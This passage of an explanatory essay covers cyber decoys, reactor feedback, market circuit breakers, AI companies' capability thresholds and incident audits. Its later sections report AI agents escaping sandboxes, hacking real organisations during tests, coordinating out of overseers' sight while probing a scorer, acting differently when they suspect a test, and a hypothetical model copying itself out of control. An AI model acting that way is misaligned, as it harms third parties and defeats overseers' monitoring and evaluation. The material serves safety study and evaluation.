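A second experiment found similar effects with decoys and other traps inside individual computers. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues asked computer specialists to steal particular data from a virtual network. Significantly fewer succeeded when the traps were present, and those who did took longer. Ferguson-Walter reports that participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

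### Whether decoys work once announced

Earlier research disagreed about whether defenders should keep decoys secret. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite a survey that found hidden deception significantly more effective, and a theory that attackers who know about deception start to see traps where none exist. Their own results favour the theory, because combining decoys with a warning changed the attackers' behaviour more than anything else the researchers tried.

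Attackers who received the warning targeted twice as many decoys, on average, as those who met decoys without a warning. They also made 45% more mistakes about what they were looking at, such as taking a decoy for a real machine or the reverse. Of the attackers who had neither decoys nor a warning, 53% tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 25% of those who had both. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that red-teamers who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated.

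The alarms may not follow the same pattern. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes a passage from Ferguson-Walter's thesis reporting that all three kinds of decoy alert were significantly more common among attackers who encountered decoys without being warned. If so, a warning adds protection but reduces the number of alerts. A hospital that mainly wants intruders to leave its old machines alone should probably announce its decoys, while a researcher who wants to observe intruders should probably keep them secret.

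The effect of a warning also depends on how much it reveals. A vague warning leaves attackers suspecting traps anywhere, whereas the user guide in the first study gave them information they could use. The experiments support announcing that decoys may exist, but not publishing where they are or how they work.

The attackers in Tularosa were also under unusual pressure. More than half normally spent a week or longer on a job, and over 70% usually worked in teams. Few correctly identified a decoy in the time available, and none appeared to use that knowledge to avoid other decoys. They faced no live defenders and no penalties for being noisy, so they may have been less careful than criminals who risk prison. An intruder with a month might do much better. The study therefore shows that simple decoys work against skilled people in a hurry, which covers many real attacks but probably not the most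 dangerous ones.

### Decoys outside the laboratory

Far fewer measurements come from honeypots in ordinary use. Defenders can't choose who attacks them, and they rarely learn about the intruders who avoided the honeypot.

*HoneyGPT* (2024) reports a three-month field trial of a honeypot in which the language model GPT-4 wrote the replies to an attacker's commands. The researchers ran it on the same network as Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with scripted replies. They presented the GPT-4 honeypot as a powerful computing server to attract criminals who hijack machines to mine cryptocurrency. In one attack, Cowrie couldn't supply the output that the attacker's commands called for, and the attack ended early. The GPT-4 honeypot could supply such output, and it recorded six types of attack action over the trial. The comparison is somewhat tilted in its favor, because the researchers tuned it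 carefully and left Cowrie on its default settings.

A honeypot that keeps attackers engaged for longer collects more information about each of them, but this doesn't show that it catches a larger share of them. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues observe in *Honeyval* (2026) that developers of language-model honeypots still lacked a common way to evaluate them. Without one, a defender can't easily compare two products, let alone predict how many break-ins either would prevent.

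The US government has nevertheless begun to promote decoys. In September 2026 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, a 22-page guide for operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. It was the agency's first guidance on the subject, according to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). The guide defines honeytokens as data or objects "with no legitimate business use" and states that any interaction with one "strongly suggests" unauthorised activity. This wording allows for other explanations, such as a curious employee.

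Chris Butera, who then led CISA's cybersecurity division, described decoys as a cheap and accurate way to find an intruder who is already inside a network. He recommended them particularly to operators with little money or staff, who can make their own honeytokens. He also thought they suited organisations that plan as though someone has already broken in. Such organisations can't rely on their outer defences, so an alarm inside the network is more useful to them.

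The security specialist Lenny Zeltser likes decoys but doubts that they will become standard. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) recalls several earlier waves of enthusiasm that faded, and has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys. Defenders have limited attention, and more urgent problems tend to use it up. He suggests adding decoys to projects that already have their attention, such as work on passwords or AI agents. Honeytokens fit that advice well because most need no work until they are triggered.

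### The race between the alarm and the intruder

An intruder who keeps trying is in a race with the decoys. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of touching a decoy and a 1% chance of succeeding unseen. The other 94% of attempts achieve nothing, and the intruder tries again. For the decoy to fire first on attempt number *k*, the previous *k* − 1 attempts must all have achieved nothing, so the probability is 0.94^(*k*−1) × 0.05. Adding this up over every possible *k* gives

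P(decoy first) = 0.05 × (1 + 0.94 + 0.94² + …) = 0.05 / 0.06 = 5/6

The decoy therefore fires first in five cases out of six. The next table shows how the race develops for one intruder.

| Attempts so far | Decoy fired first | Intruder succeeded first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 7.7% | 53.9% |
| 50 | 79.6% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 16.6% | 0.2% |

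The second column is five times the third in every row, so persistence raises an intruder's chance of setting off the alarm and their chance of succeeding by the same factor.

More intruders don't change these odds either. If 60 people attack independently and each continues until they touch a decoy or break in, the defender can expect 50 alarms and 10 unseen break-ins. With 600 attackers, the defender can expect 500 alarms and 100 unseen break-ins. The security team then has ten times as much to study, but the company has also suffered ten times as many break-ins. With only four such attackers, there is a 52% chance that at least one breaks in before touching a decoy.

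The number of alarms rises linearly with the number of intruders, so the averaging test gives H = 0. A company that faces either no intruders or 120, with equal probability, can expect 50 alarms, the same as a company that always faces 60 intruders. A decoy by itself is therefore not antifragile by Taleb's definition.

The calculation also assumes that the defender stops the intruder as soon as the alarm sounds. If the team responds slowly and the intruder makes ten more attempts, each with the same 1% chance of success, the intruder's overall chance of success rises from about 17% to about 25%. A person typing commands might need an hour for ten attempts, but an AI agent could make them in seconds. An alarm that only notifies a human may therefore be too slow for an agent, and a tripwire that stops the process automatically is considerably more valuable.

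The defender has to change one of the two probabilities to improve the odds. If extra decoys doubled the chance of contact to 10%, the alarm would come first in ten cases out of eleven. Repairing the network until the chance of unseen success fell to 0.5% would have the same effect. Alarms help with the repairs if someone studies how each intruder got in and closes that route before the next one arrives.

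### Intruders who recognise decoys

The race also assumes that an intruder's attempts are all alike, but skilled intruders choose which attempts to make. If a skilled intruder touches a decoy in 1% of attempts and succeeds unseen in 2%, a decoy raises the alarm before the intruder succeeds only one time in three. The defender may not notice, because less skilled intruders keep setting off alarms at the usual rate. The alarm count can therefore make a network look well defended while the most capable attackers get through.

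A defender can make decoys harder to recognise, but realism costs money. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes filling a fake network with "pocket litter", the documents, accounts and browsing histories of users who don't exist. The more realistic this material is, the more likely an attacker is to believe in the network, but somebody has to create it and keep it up to date. Ferguson-Walter considers keeping a honeypot safe, convincing and current too expensive for many networks, and notes that researchers haven't properly studied how realistic a honeypot needs to be to justify its cost.

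Ready-made products reduce the work, but ITPro's *How to use cyber-deception in your security strategy* warns that they still need careful placement, tuning and maintenance. According to TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception*, a decoy that doesn't suit its surroundings looks artificial, but one that copies the real network too closely can show attackers how the company organises and names its systems.

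Vero and colleagues explain that language models let defenders build honeypots that attackers can interact with at length, at little risk to the defender's real systems, because the model only simulates the machine. This should make convincing decoys cheaper to build. But attackers can use the same models to examine what they find, and nobody has yet shown which side gains more.

Most organisations are probably better off buying many cheap decoys than a few realistic ones. The decoys in the Tularosa study had only the most generic features, and professionals still failed to avoid them. An organisation that expects patient, well-funded intruders has more reason to pay for realism, but also more reason not to depend on decoys.

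### Decoys for AI agents

Developers have recently begun to test decoys on AI agents. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) reports that decoys would have interrupted 93% of sandbox escapes in a replay of recorded tests. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that Anthropic's recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of tempting scenarios. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 conference paper on honeypots for AI models, found that models usually behave better when they suspect a test.

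The first two results come from sandboxes that the researchers weakened on purpose, so the percentages describe what agents do when there is a way out, not how often a well-built sandbox has one. The 93% also comes from a replay, so it resembles the first attack in Ferguson-Walter's early study, when the red team didn't know that decoys existed. The figure is promising for agents that aren't looking for decoys, but the experiments with human attackers suggest that for agents that are, it would depend on how much they knew about them.

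An agent in such a test may leave its sandbox without intending harm, because something outside would help it finish the job a user gave it. The alarm is still correct, since the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't be, but it doesn't show why the agent left. Investigators have to read the session record to find out whether the agent was careless or hostile.

### What a clean test record is worth

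Many safety tests of AI models are honeypots in the broad sense. The tester gives the model a chance to misbehave, such as by switching off its own monitoring, and watches whether it does. If the model declines in every test, the developer may present the results as evidence that the model is safe to release.

The finding in *AutoHoney* weakens that evidence. A model might misbehave in 10% of tempting situations that it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it believes every test is real, its chance of passing 100 in a row is about one in 38,000, so a clean record would practically rule out such a model. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of tests and has about a 61% chance of passing all 100.

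A developer who initially saw a 20% chance of having such a model should still put it at about 13% after the clean record, assuming that a safe model would always pass. The developer has in effect run five tests, not 100. Another hundred such tests would add only about five more, so it would be better to spend the money on making the tests harder to recognise. Network defenders also find realism expensive.

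The problem also arises in other evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that worked out during an experiment that it was inside one of the institute's evaluations. The institute regards this as a risk to the validity of experiments, because such an agent may no longer behave as it would in ordinary use.

Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour, however. According to a reader's comment, the post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that suspicion made Google's models act more safely in some cases and less safely in others. In one example, a model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. A failed test can therefore be misleading too. Decoys have few false positives because nobody has an innocent reason to touch them, but a model that thinks its testers want it to take the bait has something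 close to an innocent reason. Testers should still investigate such a failure, because a model that misreads a test this way might also misread a real situation.

A model's suspicion could even be useful after release. The red team that searched for decoys on a network with none wasted its time, and a model that can't tell real opportunities from honeypots might likewise leave both alone. A developer could encourage this by announcing that some opportunities are decoys. But the model would then behave well only as long as it couldn't tell the difference, and the developer would find it harder to learn how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

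A developer who reports a clean record should therefore also report how often the model appeared to suspect a test, and give separate results for the tests where it showed no sign of suspicion. This correction is imperfect because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

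## Protections that tighten when a threshold is crossed

A decoy only raises an alarm, and the protection comes from whoever responds to it. In some other designs, worsening conditions increase protection directly. Engineers can build a nuclear reactor that loses power as it heats up, without operator action. A stock exchange can stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, but people at those companies have to decide whether the model has reached it and then act.

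### Reactors that lose power as they heat up

On 3 April 1986, engineers at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho ran two tests at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. In the morning they switched off the pumps that pushed liquid sodium coolant through the core. In the afternoon they cut off the system that carried the reactor's heat away. Both times the reactor heated up, and then its power fell almost to nothing. Neither test damaged it.

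The heat itself caused the fall in power. Hot metal expands, so the core spread out slightly and more neutrons escaped without splitting an atom. Fewer atoms split, so the core produced less heat. Hot sodium also rises, so the coolant kept circulating without the pumps and carried away the heat from radioactive decay.

Twenty-three days later, a reactor with the opposite property exploded at Chernobyl during a safety test at low power. Its cooling water absorbed neutrons, while graphite kept the chain reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and boiled more water. When the operators inserted the control rods to shut the reactor down, graphite sections on the rods briefly increased the power.

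A simple formula covers both cases. Suppose a disturbance adds *d* units of power, and each extra unit then changes the power by a further *k* units through heating. The total change is

ΔP = d / (1 − k)

If *d* is 10 and *k* is −1, the power settles only 5 units higher. If *k* is +0.5, it settles 20 units higher, and as *k* approaches 1 the rise grows without limit. EBR-II had a negative *k*, and Chernobyl's *k* was positive at low power.

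EBR-II's protection needed no sensor, threshold or decision, which makes this kind of protection very hard to defeat by accident. However, it covers only overheating and would not stop leaking sodium from catching fire. The reactor was also the same in the afternoon as in the morning, so it was resilient but not antifragile.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts are meant to give people time to absorb news, find cash and correct mistakes.

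The 7% breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index didn't fall 13% on any of them, so there was no second halt. On three of the four days, however, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped, with losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. The Federal Reserve was also cutting interest rates and lending heavily that month, so it is hard to tell how much the halts helped.

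China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On Monday 4 January 2016, the breaker's first day in use, the index was down 5% in the early afternoon and 7% less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January, it was down 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and 7% within about two minutes of the restart. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

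The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to expect a second, longer halt almost immediately. The regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but acknowledged that it had produced a "magnet effect". The currency was also falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

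### The rush to sell before a halt

In the magnet effect, traders who fear a halt sell before it starts, and their sales make it more likely. Suppose a trader expects to lose 5% if a halt stops her from selling, while selling in a hurry costs 0.5%. She should sell once the chance of a halt exceeds 10%, because 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. Her sale pushes the price down, which raises the chance of a halt and may persuade more patient traders to sell too.

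*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a fuller model with two groups of investors who disagree about a company's prospects. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. Since they can't sell during a halt, they must pay off their debts before it begins or risk ruin. To do so, they sell shares to the pessimists, at a price low enough to attract them. As the market nears the threshold, even minor news can greatly change the chance of a halt, so prices swing more and are more likely to hit the threshold.

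In this model, the pull comes from larger price swings, not a steady downward drift. On average, prices drift up near the threshold because investors demand a higher return for the risk. The researchers found supporting evidence in US market data. They also found that a breaker can leave investors worse or better off, depending on whether it mostly interrupts useful risk sharing or irrational speculation.

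Data from other markets are mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices of individual shares in Taiwan accelerated toward their upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit leads to a short auction. The difference makes sense because traders have less reason to rush if they can trade again within minutes.

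### If-then commitments at AI companies

An AI company makes an if-then commitment when it promises particular safeguards for models with a particular capability. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, quotes the usual formula: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay its work if necessary to get them ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted triggers of this kind, as Mengesha describes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

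Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

These thresholds only partly resemble a stock market circuit breaker. Anyone can check a stock index, and no trader can refuse the halt, but an AI company has to test its own model, interpret the result and then agree to stop at its own expense. Nobody has measured a magnet effect among AI companies, but the incentives are similar. A company close to a threshold might hurry to release a model before stricter rules apply. Unlike a trader, it might also favor the measurement that puts it below the threshold.

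### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts and sets out the definition behind it.

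The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI capability progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline. For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI gave much help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration. The company can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

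Three months earlier, Anthropic had said in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the threshold was close but had not been crossed. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident about this than before. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

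METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one set of figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public wording, "less than two", understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned toward thinking that the models had not.

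If it had, the announcement came 118 days late, which at double the usual pace equals nearly eight months of ordinary progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

A company has good reason to let expectations trigger a safeguard, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts it saw. Anthropic may well have been right to make the announcement, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

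### Who measures the trigger

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult the measurement is even with access to internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, scores on a combined index of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

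Errors of this size matter a lot near a threshold. Suppose the true factor is exactly 2 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.3. Half of all readings will fall below 2. To catch a true doubling 95% of the time, a company has to act on any reading above about 1.5 (2 − 1.645 × 0.3). It will then also act half the time when the true factor is only 1.5. A reading of 1.97 would have been well above that cutoff.

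The choice of what to measure makes an even bigger difference. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how this could be consistent with overall progress only doubling. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms normally contribute 60% of the growth and larger runs 40%, doubling the total while runs grow at their usual rate means raising the algorithms' contribution from 60 to 160, or 2.7 times. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about seven times as fast (2.7²).

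Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra concludes from this estimate that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

The tests used to measure capabilities are also becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

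Outside evaluators help, but on terms that the company sets. For its acceleration assessment, METR received internal data and interviews from mid-August to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing.

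### Whether companies can redraw the threshold

Anthropic has redrawn this threshold several times. In an earlier version, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crossed it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI development. In March 2025 the company split these into separate thresholds and defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, grew an average of 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. The threshold was therefore 35 × 35, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year. The 2026 definition uses the fastest sustained pace instead of the average, which makes it harder to meet, all else equal.

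Some changes to thresholds correct mistakes that fixed thresholds would preserve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier risk report, warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A threshold based on overall progress can detect this speedup, but one based on whether a model can replace a researcher may miss it.

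Critics worry more about who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. In a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one objected that the trigger now depended on the personal judgment of the company's leaders instead of the results of tests chosen in advance. If the company adopts a new threshold only after a model has crossed the old one, it is hard to judge whether the change corrects a poor test or excuses a broken promise.

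The companies have serious reasons for wanting this flexibility. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main argument for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. A company that paused alone would fall behind, and less careful rivals might then set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, although readers could easily think the company had bound itself.

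Mengesha lists more ordinary reasons. False alarms damage a threshold's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Fixed triggers also limit managers' freedom when companies compete, and vague ones preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and rivals. False alarms are a problem for everyone, but the bargaining power mainly benefits the company.

Mengesha notes that under Anthropic's approach, the company can lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. Its protection would then weaken just as the danger from the whole industry increased, which is closer to Chernobyl's feedback than to EBR-II's. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. The clause may still be rational for each company, so a threshold that applies to the whole industry would be much more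 valuable than separate promises.

### Whether the stronger safeguard exists

A circuit breaker needs no preparation on the day because the exchange can always stop trading, but some of the safeguards in AI policies have not been invented yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) repeated the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The announcement of the 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites a RAND report that calls strong protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against state-level attackers "currently not possible". A company would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

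One company can keep a promise of that kind only by stopping before the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. This is more honest than promising a safeguard that nobody can build, but it means that crossing the threshold no longer guarantees the protection the company considers appropriate.

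According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work when it reaches the threshold for accelerated research, and to use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal testing for jailbreaks. Two days after the announcement, Zinner found the company still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Stock exchanges, by contrast, decide what a trading halt involves before a 7% fall triggers one.

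Existing safeguards can also lapse. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what models answer, had left a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. According to the security blogger's commentary, this led Anthropic to raise its assessment of past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Anthropic nominally had the right safeguard, but its capability threshold didn't reveal the gap. Testing a model doesn't show whether the filter around it is working, so the filter has to be tested as well.

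### When prevention has already failed

Capability thresholds are meant to bring in protection before any harm occurs. Mengesha argues that the policies that set them contain too little about what happens after harm occurs. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself further. The company might already have every required safeguard, and moving to a higher safety level wouldn't retrieve the copy. Cloud providers, other developers and governments might all need to act, and they would be discussing how for the first time.

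Mengesha proposes a register in which companies and public bodies would file plans for such scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and an organisation that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. Companies might still file impressive plans they had no ability or intention to carry out, so Mengesha also recommends regular exercises.

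Sharing the plans would also reduce uncertainty about what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know exactly where the dangerous threshold lay. Vague thresholds might reduce the magnet effect by giving companies no exact line to race toward, but these experiments suggest they could also make companies less willing to hold back together. It is probably better to publish the threshold and start tightening safeguards well before it, in steps small enough that no single one is worth racing to avoid.

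## Audits set off by incidents

The exercises Mengesha recommends would prepare companies for an accident. An incident-triggered audit begins after something has gone wrong. Investigators search for further cases and try to find the causes. In the summer of 2026, an accident at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins it had overlooked for months.

### How one company's incident exposed another's

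In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its released products, because those would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they exploited flaws in the software around them, shared what they learned, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

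Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found worrying records on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

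In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, the prompt incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used one victim's credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

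Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package had automatically removed it within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August, Britain's AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* attributes 17 events to the model and reports that AISI itself detected and contained the activity, with no known harm. Testers can therefore catch this behaviour without an incident at another company to prompt them.

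### Months between event and discovery

OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how significant these observations were.

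According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were exchanging messages through a shared service, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The response was resilient because the service had recovered, but OpenAI hadn't yet learned what it needed to know about the agents.

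Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems.

| Event | When it happened | When the company recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 26 May | Late May by one team, after 19 July by security leaders | About 8 weeks for the leaders |
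| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

Anthropic's delays were longer partly because hardly anyone was monitoring the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is likely to miss rare events. If six runs are bad and a company checks a random 1% of all its runs, its chance of picking at least one of the bad ones is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%.

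### How much a wider search can rule out

Anthropic's July review also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. The AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, including those that contained the incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, before METR had started its review.

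Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but they are a small test of such a search. If the search catches a fraction *r* of incidents, and each is equally hard to find, it will find all four with probability *r*⁴. A search that catches 90% of incidents would find all four about 66% of the time, and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but the search could still miss a substantial share of incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed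 the search, so a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise. The company reported only that it found nothing else as serious, so there may have been milder cases.

### From a faulty test to a faulty model

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and gives it tools. On this reading, Claude had acted fairly reasonably given the false information it had, and the main fix was to seal the test environment. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

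By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

Much of the new evidence came from replaying the incidents. The investigators paused a recorded run just before an important decision, changed what the model had seen, and continued the run from that point many times. If a false belief had caused the harmful action, correcting the belief should have prevented the action.

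Stronger evidence that the systems were real mostly didn't change what Mythos 5 did. At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those replays the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

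Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated its access as authorized. It interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. A notice on the target system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear limits might well have prevented this incident, but they would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it had just been reminded of its limits, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

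The replays also undermined the encouraging part of the July account. When the investigators returned the research model to the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time, so the original decision may have been luck. Without the replays, Anthropic might have kept treating that decision as a sign that newer models were safer.

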